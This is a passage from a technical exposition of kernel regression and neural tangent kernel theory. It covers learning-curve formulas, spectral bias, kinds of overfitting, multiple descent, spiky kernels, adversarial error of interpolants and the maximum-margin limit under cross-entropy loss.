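| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1.002 |
| 500 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.522 |

When the target is a weak mode, training on 20 examples gives a higher error than training on none, because the estimator fits most of the labels with stronger modes that happen to match them. Simon and colleagues showed that the first few examples raise the error for every mode whose eigenvalue is below Σμⱼ²/(2Σμⱼ), which is 0.18 here. They saw the same rise in kernel regression and in trained networks.

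The norm bound is loose in this example. For labels from mode j, the squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y averages Lⱼ/μⱼ, which is 0.93 for the top mode. With 20 examples, the leading term of the bound, adapted to this kernel, is then about 0.75, while the root-mean-square error is 0.08. For one of the ten middle modes, the leading term is 1.86, which does not constrain a loss that cannot exceed 1, even though the estimator recovers more than half of the mode.

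Real kernels rarely have eigenvalues in such clear steps. If the eigenvalues fall like j⁻ᵇ, c falls like n⁻ᵇ, so the boundary between recovered and unrecovered modes lies near mode n. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) turns this into the rule of thumb that the test error is roughly the target's power beyond the first n modes. The rule describes how the error scales but can get its size wrong. In the case with 20 examples, it would predict no error for the ten middle modes, where the formula gives 0.231.

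Bordelon and colleagues derived the corresponding rate. If the target's power falls like j⁻ᵃ and the labels are noiseless, the ridgeless estimator's error falls like n^(−min(a − 1, 2b)). For the ReLU tangent kernel, b is (d + 1)/d, so the fastest rate in ten dimensions is n^(−2.2). The norm bound, squared for comparison, never falls faster than 1/n.

### How well the formula predicts real learning curves

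Applying the formula to images requires the eigenvalues of the kernel on the image distribution. Simon and colleagues estimate them from the kernel matrix of about 10,000 images and project the labels onto its eigenvectors to get the coefficients vⱼ. Solving for c at each n then gives the learning curve, with no constants to fit. For several classes, one applies the formula to each output and adds the errors. The decomposition takes about as much computation as kernel regression on the entire sample, so the method explains a learning curve but does not reduce the computation needed to obtain it.

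The main early tests covered both kernel regression and trained networks.

| | Data and target | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues | waves of one frequency on a sphere in 30 dimensions | one hidden layer, 10,000 units | test errors on the predicted curves |
| Bordelon and colleagues | 8,000 MNIST images | a trained network and the tangent kernel | both on the predicted curve |
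| Canatar and colleagues | a noisy linear function of 25 inputs | one hidden layer, 50,000 units | agreement up to a certain n, then a departure |
| Simon and colleagues | pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes, and artificial targets | four hidden layers, 500 units each | good agreement for learnability and error |

Canatar and colleagues attribute the departure at large n to the network's finite width, because kernel regression stayed on the curve. Simon and colleagues varied the width from infinity down to 20 units, subtracting the network's initial output from its later output. They found the formula's predictions informative down to about 50 units, though larger learning rates worsened the agreement. Most of these targets were simple or binary, and the networks were fully connected. The tests therefore support the formula where the kernel description already holds, but they don't show that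 ordinary image networks follow it.

Later work made the formula easier to apply. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) replaces the measured eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with a closed-form expression derived for Gaussian data, which obtains the eigenvalues from the covariance matrix of the inputs. The expression applies to kernels that do not change when all the inputs rotate together. Predicting learning curves for image tasks then no longer requires a kernel matrix, and the predictions worked on datasets such as CIFAR-5m (an enlarged relative of CIFAR-10) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

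*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the formula to inputs that are short lists of examples. It compares the formula's predictions with the results of a Gaussian kernel trained on the real lists and on Gaussian features with the same means and covariances. The results on Gaussian features match the predictions at every n. This confirms the formula, but only where its main assumption holds by construction, so it is a weaker test than agreement on the real lists.

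*On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) uses the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix as targets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and reports that the 2021 estimator of Simon and colleagues did not track the error at all for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The paper's own simpler estimator closely followed the size of the error for roughly the first 250 eigenvectors on MNIST and 300 on Fashion-MNIST. The 2021 estimator may have failed partly because a finite sample determines the eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues poorly. This failure matters little for labels with most of their power in the leading modes, but it makes the estimator less useful for other labels.

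### Low frequencies first on the sphere

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a circle, and all harmonics of the same frequency q share one eigenvalue. When the dimension d is large, there are about dᑫ/q! harmonics of frequency q. The eigenvalues of all the harmonics add up to k(x, x), which is fixed, so each high-frequency harmonic must have a tiny eigenvalue.

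This leads to learning in stages. Bordelon and colleagues found that when n is of order dˡ, the estimator has learned the frequencies below l, is still learning frequency l, and has learned nothing of the higher ones. Within a stage, the error in frequency l eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of examples. In 30 dimensions there are 30 waves of frequency 1, 464 of frequency 2, 4,930 of frequency 3 and 40,455 of frequency 4, and learning each group takes a number of examples comparable to its size. In one of their experiments, a network with 500 units per layer began to learn a target of frequency 2 only with more than about 200 examples, and did not learn a target of frequency 4 at any sample size tested.

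The frequencies above the current stage create the implicit ridge, and any power the target has at those frequencies acts as extra noise. Canatar and colleagues calculated that deeper ReLU networks have a larger implicit ridge at low frequencies because their eigenvalues fall more slowly with frequency. A large ridge suppresses the peaks that noise can cause in a learning curve, but it also slows learning.

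The preference for low degrees is not specific to spheres. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate it by fitting a function on the interval from −1 to 1 with Legendre polynomials, a standard set of orthogonal polynomials. In their usual normalisation, the degree-10 polynomial has 1/21 of the mean square of the constant polynomial, so it needs a coefficient 4.6 times as large to produce a component of the same size. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses low degrees where possible. When they varied how strongly the normalisation favours low degrees, the test error over three targets had a wide minimum, so a kernel's preference needs to suit the task only roughly.

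### When the target does not match the kernel

If MNIST images were spread uniformly over a sphere in 784 dimensions, there would be about 308,000 waves of frequency 2, and learning a general function of that frequency would take about as many images. Kernel regression classifies the digits well with far fewer images because real images vary mostly in a few directions. The kernel therefore has a small number of large eigenvalues, and much of the labels' power is in the corresponding modes.

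Canatar and colleagues measure this match by the share of the target's power in the first j modes, as a function of j. If two noiseless targets have the same kernel and inputs, and one has a larger share for every j, then under the formula its error relative to its total power is smaller at every n. They compared two tasks on MNIST, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9. Although the tangent kernel had nearly the same eigenvalues on both sets of images, the labels of the first task had more of their power in the leading modes, and the error on that task fell faster with n.

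An extreme mismatch is the parity function. Each input consists of d numbers equal to 1 or −1, and the label is their product. Changing any one number reverses the label, so no input resembles its neighbours. Every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs has the products of subsets of the coordinates as its eigenfunctions. When d is odd, there are 2ᵈ⁻¹ products of an odd number of coordinates, and for the kernels of fully connected networks the product of all d has the smallest eigenvalue among them. Its average learnability is therefore no larger than that of any other product in this group. Since all the learnabilities add up to n, it is at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹, and Simon and colleagues conclude that the average squared error is at least

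(1 − n/2ᵈ⁻¹)².

This argument does not require a Gaussian assumption. For d = 21, an estimator with 100,000 examples still has an error of at least 0.82, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere, and reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples. The difficulty comes from the poor match between kernel and target, since a method that knows the label is a product of some of the coordinates can identify those coordinates from a few dozen examples by solving linear equations.

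## What happens when the labels are noisy

Suppose each label is the value of a true function plus noise, yᵢ = f°(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the noise is independent between examples and has mean zero and variance σ². A wide network that starts at zero and trains to the end fits the noise along with the signal. Because its final prediction is linear in the labels, the two contributions separate:

f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹f°(X) + k(x, X)K⁻¹ε.

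The first term is the prediction from clean labels. If f° has a finite kernel norm, the squared error of this term falls at least as fast as ‖f°‖²/n, up to logarithmic factors, as Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai point out in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants* (2020). The second term comes from the noise alone and adds σ²‖q‖² to the expected squared error at an input x, where q = K⁻¹k(X, x) contains the weights that the estimator gives to the n labels. At a training input, one entry of q is 1 and the rest are 0, so the prediction keeps all the noise in that input's label. Fitting the noise does little harm if ‖q‖² is small at most other inputs, which requires the prediction there to average many labels.

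With one input variable, this averaging does not happen. A wide ReLU network with biases, trained in both layers, learns to join neighbouring data points with straight segments. At a fraction u of the way from one training input to the next, the prediction weights their labels by 1 − u and u, so ‖q‖² = (1 − u)² + u², which averages ⅔ over the segment. More examples shorten the segments, but each prediction still depends on only two labels, so the noise adds ⅔σ² to the error however large the training set is.

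### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, 2022) classify learning methods by how their excess error behaves as n grows and the input distribution stays fixed. The excess error is the expected squared error on new noisy labels minus σ², the part that no method can avoid. Overfitting is benign if the excess error tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive, finite number, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the error tends to that of random guessing. Statisticians call a method consistent if its excess error tends to zero, so benign overfitting is consistent interpolation.

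To classify kernels, Mallinar and colleagues take the average-case formula for the test error to the limit of large n. The error from the true function vanishes, and what remains is σ² times the noise prefactor n/(n − Σⱼ Lⱼ²), where Lⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + c) is the learnability of mode j. For eigenvalues μⱼ = j⁻ᵇ with b > 1, the condition that the learnabilities add up to n becomes an integral:

∫₀^∞ dj/(1 + cjᵇ) = n.

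Integration by parts shows that squaring the integrand multiplies the integral by 1 − 1/b. Hence Σⱼ Lⱼ² ≈ (1 − 1/b)n, and the prefactor tends to b. The total error tends to bσ² and the excess to (b − 1)σ², a limit that Mallinar and colleagues obtained by a longer calculation.

| Eigenvalues μⱼ | Kernels | Limit of the excess error | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| j⁻¹(log j)⁻ᵃ with a > 1 | no well-known kernel | 0 | benign |
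| j⁻ᵇ with b > 1 | Laplacian, ReLU tangent kernel | (b − 1)σ² | tempered |
| j^(−log j), or a faster decay | Gaussian | infinite | catastrophic |

If the eigenvalues fall quickly, about n modes have a learnability close to 1, so the squares of the learnabilities sum to nearly n and the prefactor becomes huge. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the learnabilities still sum to n but are spread over many more than n modes, so the sum of their squares is small. A fixed ridge term makes overfitting benign for all these kernels because it keeps the sum of the learnabilities far below n.

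The eigenvalues of the ReLU tangent kernel fall like j^(−(d+1)/d), so its overfitting is tempered, with an excess error of σ²/d. Wide networks with other activations can overfit catastrophically, because almost any kernel on a sphere, including the Gaussian kernel, is the tangent kernel of some wide network.

For d = 1, the formula gives an excess of σ² for the ReLU network, whereas the straight segments give ⅔σ². The formula classifies the network correctly but gets the constant wrong, because its Gaussian assumption describes waves on a line poorly. When Mallinar and colleagues built artificial kernels with truly Gaussian eigenfunctions, the error at 1,024 examples was close to bσ². They also fitted pure-noise labels at random inputs on spheres. The Laplacian kernel's error levelled off, while the Gaussian kernel's error grew with n. Adding a ridge of 0.1 made the Gaussian kernel's error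 fall towards zero instead. Without the ridge, its error began to grow at larger n in higher dimensions.

Ordinary networks trained to fit every label also looked tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image network with unusually many channels per layer, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. As the training set grew, the test error approached a limit above zero, and this limit was higher when a larger share of the labels was flipped. In a smaller experiment, a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 500 units was trained to learn the constant function 1 from labels with noise of variance 1. Its test error came close to the optimum early in training, then rose once the training error fell below the noise variance. Early stopping avoids this rise. These networks were not necessarily in the kernel regime, so the experiments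 show the same pattern but don't confirm its cause.

### Why more data does not help in a fixed dimension

Several groups have proved, without the average-case formula, that interpolation with common kernels is inconsistent when d stays fixed. Alexander Rakhlin and Xiyu Zhai proved this in 2018 for the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/w) in odd dimensions. Their result holds even if one chooses the width w after seeing the data. The norm of this kernel is a Sobolev norm of order (d + 1)/2, which is a whole number when d is odd, so it involves only ordinary derivatives.

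If the kernel width w is much smaller than the distance between neighbouring inputs, the smallest-norm interpolant drops to zero between the examples and misses the true function. If w is larger, the interpolant cannot change quickly, so after fitting a noisy label it stays wrong over a neighbourhood that fills about 1/n of the input space. There are about n such neighbourhoods, so together they fill a share of the space that stays fixed as n grows.

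Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, extended the result to translation-invariant kernels, which depend only on x − x′. They place the inputs on an evenly spaced grid, on a circle or its higher-dimensional counterpart, where Fourier analysis gives the error exactly. On a circle with n grid points, two waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of n take the same values at every training input. Collect the kernel's Fourier coefficients into n groups of such frequencies. The noise then adds to the squared error

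σ² × the average over the groups of (sum of the squared coefficients)/(sum of the coefficients)².

If the kernel is much wider than the grid spacing, one coefficient dominates most groups and the ratio is not small. If it is much narrower, many coefficients in a group are nearly equal, so the ratio is small and the noise adds little error, but the interpolant is close to zero between the grid points. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that, for every non-zero target with a square-integrable derivative, no kernel width avoids both errors. Their result covers the Gaussian, Laplacian and Cauchy kernels, among others.

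With a Laplacian kernel of fixed width, the average ratio tends to ⅔, as it does for straight segments. With a Gaussian kernel it tends to 1. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so on a grid the noise adds at most σ², even with the Gaussian kernel. The catastrophic growth that Mallinar and colleagues observed therefore requires irregularly spaced inputs. A proof on a grid can show that a kernel is inconsistent, but not whether it is tempered or catastrophic.

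The ReLU tangent kernel is not translation-invariant. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, cover it by making assumptions about the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions instead:

- The eigenvalues fall like j⁻ᵇ with b > 1.
- Every function with smoothness above 1/b is bounded, on the scale where smoothness 1 means a finite kernel norm. This holds, for example, when all the eigenfunctions share one bound.
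- The kernel is Hölder continuous, which limits how abruptly it can change.
- The noise variance is at least σ² at every input.

Under these conditions, for every ε > 0, the expected squared error is at least Cσ²n^(−ε) with high probability over the inputs once n is large enough, where C is a constant. The same bound holds for a sufficiently wide mirrored ReLU network trained to convergence on inputs from a sphere.

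The proof compares the interpolant with ridge regression. Adding a ridge term can only reduce the error from noise, so the error from noise at any λ > 0 is a lower bound for the interpolant's. For a loss averaged over the examples, ridge regression fits about λ^(−1/b) modes, so the error from noise is about σ²λ^(−1/b)/n. Earlier work had justified this estimate only for λ above about n^(−1/2). Li and colleagues extended it almost down to n⁻ᵇ, where the number of fitted modes is close to n and the error from noise is close to σ².

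Their bound excludes every rate of the form n^(−ε), but it does not prove inconsistency. It holds only once n exceeds a threshold that depends on ε, so the error could still shrink like 1/log n. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved inconsistency for the ReLU tangent kernel with inputs spread over a whole sphere of any fixed dimension. They showed that the interpolant's expected excess error is at least a constant times σ². The result also holds when training stops very late or when the ridge term is very small, up to a constant times n^(−(d+1)/d) for an averaged loss.

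A second theorem of Haas and colleagues applies to any function that overfits, however it was obtained. Suppose its training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and its kernel norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant. If the norm is a Sobolev norm of order between d/2 and 3d/4, as it is for the ReLU tangent kernel in all but the lowest dimensions, the excess error again stays above a constant times σ². To fit a fixed fraction of Gaussian noise, a function must be wrong at a fixed fraction of the examples, and the limit on its norm forces it to be wrong around them too. The theorem does not cover functions that change much more sharply than the minimum-norm interpolant, so they might avoid this error.

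### Why noise can be harmless in high dimensions

In all these theorems, n grows while d stays fixed. In 2018, Tengyuan Liang and Alexander Rakhlin studied the case where n and d grow in proportion and found that kernel interpolation can predict well from noisy labels if the data have a favourable structure, for example if they vary mostly in a few directions. In later work, n grows like a power of d, n = d^γ.

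A high dimension helps because the implicit ridge from the unlearned frequencies stays large as n grows. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, let l be the largest whole number not above γ, and let K_low be the part of K from frequencies up to l. The higher frequencies add κ, the total of their eigenvalues, to each diagonal entry of K, and κ is of order one. They add little to the other entries, because two random inputs in d dimensions are almost orthogonal. Their cosine is about 1/√d, and the high-frequency part depends on its power l + 1. If γ is not a whole number, n is too small for these entries to add up, and

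K ≈ K_low + κI.

The interpolant therefore behaves like ridge regression of strength κ on polynomials of degree up to l, plus a high-frequency correction that makes the function match every label. This correction is large at the training inputs and almost zero at a typical new input. Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Andrea Montanari proved this approximation in 2019, along with the result that kernel regression learns the frequencies in stages.

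Montanari and Yiqiao Zhong extended the account in 2020 to two-layer networks of finite width in the kernel regime. Once the number of parameters far exceeds n, the network can interpolate, and its test error is close to that of the infinite-width kernel. The extra ridge comes from the high-degree components of the activation function.

Splitting K in this way also gives the size of the error from noise. Fitting about d^l low-frequency harmonics costs σ²/n each, or σ²d^l/n in total. The high-frequency correction for a single label has a mean square of order d^(−(l+1)) at a new input, so n noisy labels contribute about σ²n/d^(l+1). Liang and colleagues proved that the error from noise is at most a constant times

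σ²(d^l/n + n/d^(l+1)).

For d = 100, ignoring constants, the bracket is 0.2 at 1,000 examples, about 1 at 10,000 and 0.2 again at 100,000, so more data can make the predictions worse. Liang and colleagues call this pattern multiple descent. The error peaks when n is close to a whole power of d, because there are then just enough examples to start fitting the next group of harmonics but too few to determine them well. The valleys lie between these peaks, at n = d^(l+1/2), where the bracket is of order n^(−1/(2l+1)). This is n^(−1/3) in the first valley after n = d and n^(−1/5) in the next, so high dimension helps less as n grows.

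The theorem assumes a smooth target and inputs with independent coordinates rather than inputs on a sphere. For kernels like the NTK, the second term gains a factor of log d. The bounds limit the error only from above, so they do not prove that peaks exist. But in experiments with 5,000 examples and varying d, the measured error from noise peaked at the predicted positions.

Matching lower bounds followed in Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions*. For uniform inputs on a sphere and a target of smoothness s, where s = 1 again means a finite kernel norm, the squared error of the interpolant is of order

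d^(l−γ) + d^(γ−l−1) + d^(−(l+1)s).

The first two terms come from the noise, and the third comes from the part of the target with degree above l. All three shrink as d grows if s > 0 and γ is not a whole number. If γ is a whole number, the noise contributes an error of order one however large d becomes, so interpolation is inconsistent. It is also inconsistent at s = 0, because a fixed share of the target's size can remain in the degrees above l.

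Interpolation can be consistent and still converge more slowly than the best method. Zhang and colleagues compared its rate with the best rate any method can achieve over all targets of smoothness s. Interpolation is optimal for every s > 0 when γ is at most ½, but only for rough targets when γ is larger. The upper limit on s is ½ at γ = 1.5 and 0.1 at γ = 1.8. For s = 1 and γ = 1.5, the error of interpolation falls like d^(−1/2), while the lower bound for all methods falls like d⁻¹.

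How far this applies to real data depends on the data's effective dimension. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so γ is about 1.65. If the images were spread uniformly over a sphere, d/n would be 0.013 and n/d² would be 0.10, and noise would add roughly a tenth of its variance to the error. But digits vary mostly in a few directions. If their effective dimension were 15, γ would be about 4.1, which is close to a peak, and the theory for a fixed dimension might describe the data better.

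### Adding a spike to the kernel

In high dimensions, the kernel matrix contains an approximate multiple of the identity because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. One can also build such a term into the kernel. Haas and colleagues add a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel k:

k′(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + ρ s((x − x′)/w).

The function s is itself a kernel, such as the Laplacian one, with s(0) = 1. The numbers ρ and w are the height and width of the spike. If w is much smaller than the distance between any two training inputs, the spikes do not overlap and the kernel matrix becomes K + ρI. At a new input away from the examples, the spike is close to zero, and the prediction is

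k(x, X)(K + ρI)⁻¹y,

the ridge estimator of the original kernel with λ = ρ. At the training inputs, the interpolant rises or falls abruptly to match the labels.

For the two training points on the circle, at 0 and 60 degrees with labels 1 and 0, the minimum-norm interpolant with a spike of height 1 predicts 0.407 at 30 degrees, exactly as ridge regression with λ = 1 does. Its prediction is about 0.630 just beside the first training input and jumps to 1 at that input. It is about 0.116 just beside the second and drops to 0 at that input. The interpolant therefore has no training error but equals a regularised estimator almost everywhere.

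Haas and colleagues proved that if the spike's height and width shrink at suitable rates as n grows, the interpolant is consistent in any fixed dimension and for a wide range of input distributions. For inputs with a bounded density, the width of a Laplacian spike must fall slightly faster than n^(−2/d), because the closest two of n random inputs are about n^(−2/d) apart. With a well-chosen height, the squared error for a target of Sobolev order p falls like n^(−2p/(2p+d)), up to logarithmic factors. When p is above d/2, no method can have a better rate.

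The ordinary and spiky estimators both have zero training error and each minimises a kernel norm, but the two norms penalise spikes differently. Under k′, a separate spike of height a at one example adds only about a²/ρ to the squared norm. Under the ReLU tangent kernel in two or more dimensions, the norm of a spike grows without limit as the spike narrows, so the minimum-norm interpolant spreads the noise into the surrounding space. The effect of interpolating noisy labels therefore depends on the shape of the kernel. Haas and colleagues also point out that two kernels can give a finite norm to exactly the same functions and still generalise very differently. So showing that shallow and deep ReLU kernels have the same eigenvalue exponent does not show that depth is irrelevant in the kernel regime.

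The spike can come from the activation function. For a narrow Gaussian spike of width parameter γ, Haas and colleagues found that the tangent kernel needs an additional term close to

√γ sin(√(2/γ) z + π/4),

where z is the input to the hidden unit. In one experiment they used γ = 1/5,000, which adds to the ReLU a wave of amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100. They trained a network with 20,000 hidden units from a mirrored start on 15 points of a circle, with labels equal to the first coordinate plus noise of variance 0.25. The network fitted all the labels, and its test error stayed near the optimum, while the test error of an ordinary ReLU network grew as it fitted the noise. Replacing the activation by a plain ReLU after training removed the spikes and left the smooth signal. This confirms the mechanism on a tiny problem, and it remains unclear how to design such activations for larger architectures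 and datasets.

### Small average error and large worst-case error

A spike hardly affects the average error because a random test input almost never falls on it. Someone who can alter the input slightly may still be able to find it. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, measure this risk by letting an adversary move each test input x to any point x′ within a distance r. The adversarial error is the expected value of

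max (f(x′) − f°(x))² over all x′ within r of x.

For r = 0 it is the ordinary squared error. Over targets of bounded Sobolev norm of order p, the best possible adversarial error is of order

r^(2 min(1, p)) + n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the true function can change within the distance r. Hou and colleagues proved that wide networks in the kernel regime reach this rate with early stopping, but that the adversarial error of the minimum-norm interpolant diverges.

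For Gaussian noise, counting the training examples within the adversary's reach explains the divergence. Suppose 10,000 training inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and r = 0.1. Away from the edges, a circle of radius r contains about 314 of them, and the largest of 314 noise values is typically about 3σ. An interpolant fits that example's label exactly, noise included, so if f° is nearly constant over the circle, the adversary can cause a squared error of about 9σ². As n grows, the circle contains more examples and the largest noise value increases, so the squared error grows roughly like 2σ² log n.

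The count depends only on the function matching its labels, so changing the kernel cannot remove the problem. Hou and colleagues prove that the spiky estimator of Haas and colleagues also has infinite adversarial risk after finite training time, even though its average error tends to zero.

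## What changes with cross-entropy loss

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train on cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. With two classes and labels yᵢ = 1 or −1, this loss is

L = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))).

The output f(x), called the logit, corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) for class 1, and its sign determines the predicted class. The tangent kernel is defined as before, but training no longer has the finite endpoint that the squared-error argument depends on.

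### Which steps fail

The chain rule holds for any loss. Let pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢf(xᵢ))) be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example i. Under gradient flow, the prediction at any input x follows

dfₜ(x)/dt = Σᵢ kₜ(x, xᵢ)yᵢpᵢ.

With a fixed kernel, this equation describes kernel logistic regression. It is nonlinear in the outputs because pᵢ depends on f(xᵢ) through an exponential, so the matrix exponential does not solve it. Lee and colleagues integrate it numerically.

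A single example with label 1 and kernel value s does have a simple solution. Starting from zero output, it is

f + eᶠ = 1 + st.

Under cross-entropy the output grows like log(st) without limit, whereas under squared error it would settle at the label. For s = 1 the output reaches 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The loss is positive at every finite output and tends to zero only as the output goes to infinity. The same is true of n examples whenever the data are separable, meaning that the model contains a function whose output has the same sign as the label on every example. If K is invertible, the data are separable because the model can fit any labels.

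The proof that the kernel stays fixed no longer works, because it relies on exponentially decaying errors to keep the parameters' total movement finite. In the example above, the error p is about 1/(st) late in training, so its integral grows like log t, and no ball of fixed radius around θ₀ contains the whole path.

For squared error, the squared gradient with respect to the outputs is exactly twice the loss, so gradient flow always removes at least a fixed fraction of the loss per unit of time. For cross-entropy on a well-fitted example, the loss and its gradient are both about e^(−yf), so the squared gradient is negligible compared with the loss.

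The argument still holds up to a fixed time T. Each pᵢ is at most 1, so the parameters move a distance of at most B√n T, where B bounds the norm of the gradient matrix J. The kernel of a wide enough network stays nearly constant over that distance. The argument breaks down when the width is fixed and training continues forever.

Lee and colleagues proved their linearisation theorem only for squared error, but they also tested cross-entropy. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units behaved much like its linearisation when both were trained on 50,000 MNIST digits. In a second experiment, with tanh networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, the outputs kept growing late in training. Narrower networks had separated from their linearisations early on, and the gap could become large at that late stage. The gap opened later in wider networks.

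### The maximum-margin classifier

Suppose now that the kernel really is constant. The outputs diverge, but the predictor divided by its norm converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models, which include the linearised network. In the kernel form given by Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, the limiting direction is that of the solution to

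minimise ‖f‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

For labels of ±1, the minimum-norm interpolant solves the same problem with equalities instead of inequalities. Cross-entropy therefore allows an output to be larger in magnitude than its label. By the representer theorem, the solution has the form f(x) = k(x, X)α, so the problem reduces to minimising αᵀKα subject to yᵢ(Kα)ᵢ ≥ 1. The solution is the maximum-margin classifier, also called the hard-margin support vector machine. In feature space, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example is 1/‖f‖, so minimising the norm maximises this distance, which is the margin.

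To see why gradient flow finds it, start from zero output and integrate the prediction equation:

fₜ(x) = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ is the integral of pᵢ up to time t.

Late in training, pᵢ is about e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ)), so the examples nearest the boundary contribute exponentially more than the others. Their coefficients keep growing while the rest level off. The maximum-margin solution also depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, because any example with yᵢf(xᵢ) > 1 has a coefficient of zero.

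Two points are enough to separate this classifier from the interpolant. Take the linear kernel x·x′ in the plane, so that f(x) = w·x, with the label 1 at (1, 0) and the label −1 at (−3, −1). The constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (1, 0). Its output at the second point is −3. An interpolant must bring that output back to exactly −1, which requires the weights (1, −2) and a squared length of 5 instead of 1. At the new input (1, 1), the maximum-margin classifier outputs 1 and the interpolant −1, so they predict different classes. (For the two training points on the circle, with labels 1 and −1, both constraints hold with equality and the two solutions coincide.)

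Convergence to this direction is very slow. Gradient flow on the two points reaches weights of about (6.90, 0.24) at t = 1,000 and (13.8, 0.24) at t = 1,000,000. Between those times the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, but the angle to the limiting direction only halves. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in general, the direction converges only logarithmically in the loss. They suggest that this helps explain why further training can be useful after the training error reaches zero, even if the validation loss is rising. The loss on a misclassified validation example increases as the outputs grow, even though the boundary may still be improving.

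The initial output f₀ also matters less than under squared error. It stays the same size while the trained part of the function grows, so it does not affect the limiting classifier. The trained part grows only logarithmically, however, so f₀ takes a long time to become negligible.

Classifiers with a large margin have generalisation guarantees, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that these can explain why the selected solution predicts well. As with the interpolant, how useful the guarantee is depends on the norm. Bach and Chizat compare two norms for networks with one hidden layer. If only the output weights are trained, the features are fixed and the result is the maximum-margin classifier in the kernel norm, whether width or training time goes to infinity first. If both layers are trained, with a factor of 1/m in front of the sum over hidden units,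 the features change, and the limit, if it exists, is the maximum-margin classifier in the variation norm. This norm adds up the absolute values of the output weights instead of their squares, so it favours functions built from few units.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using 1,000 ReLU units and data whose class depended on only two of the input coordinates. Training both layers gave lower test error in higher dimensions. The paper attributes this to the margin in the variation norm, which does not shrink as irrelevant dimensions are added when the classes depend on a hidden low-dimensional structure.

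### Why the kernel cannot stay fixed for ever

The maximum-margin result for the kernel of all the layers assumes a constant kernel, which a network of finite width cannot maintain as its outputs diverge. The toy network f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼwⱼx shows the conflict. Its relation between kernel and output,

sₜ² = s₀² + 4(fₜ² − f₀²)/m,

holds for every loss, because the derivative of the loss is a common factor of df/dt and ds/dt and cancels. Under cross-entropy, f goes to infinity, and so does the kernel s, at every finite width.

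With s₀ = 2 and f₀ = 0, the kernel of a network with m units doubles when the output reaches √(3m), which can take a very long time. A network with 100 units reaches the required output of 17.3 at a time of about 8 million, and one with 10,000 units reaches the required 173 at about 10⁷⁵.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved a general version for fully connected and residual ReLU networks with biases. (A residual network adds each layer's input to its output.) At any finite width and from any initial weights, there are two inputs x and x′ for which

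sup |kₜ(x, x′) − k(x, x′)| ≥ λₘᵢₙ/(2n²),

where the supremum runs over all times t ≥ 0 and λₘᵢₙ is again the smallest eigenvalue of K.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that every entry of the kernel matrix stays within λₘᵢₙ/(2n²) of its limit. Changes this small, summed over all n² entries, would leave the smallest eigenvalue at least λₘᵢₙ/2. The loss falls at a rate of at least the smallest eigenvalue times Σᵢ pᵢ², so the loss would go to zero and every training output to plus or minus infinity. But each output is a sum of m terms, each the product of an output weight and a hidden activation, so at least one weight or activation would be unbounded. Since kₜ(x, x) contains the squares of both, the kernel would also be unbounded, which contradicts the assumption.

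The lower bound does not depend on the width, so the kernel cannot converge to its limit uniformly over all times. For 1,000 examples and λₘᵢₙ = 0.003, however, the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far too small to affect predictions. The evidence for large changes in the kernel comes from experiments. Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six evenly spaced points of a circle with alternating labels. Over 10,000 epochs, the outputs diverged at all six points and the kernel moved away from its initial shape. In a network of width 500 trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits, the kernel values they tracked at three points also diverged over 100,000 epochs. Yu and colleagues did not prove that the kernel goes to infinity or find how fast it grows. Their argument extends to other convex losses that always decrease as yᵢf(xᵢ) grows.

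### Two ways to keep the kernel regime

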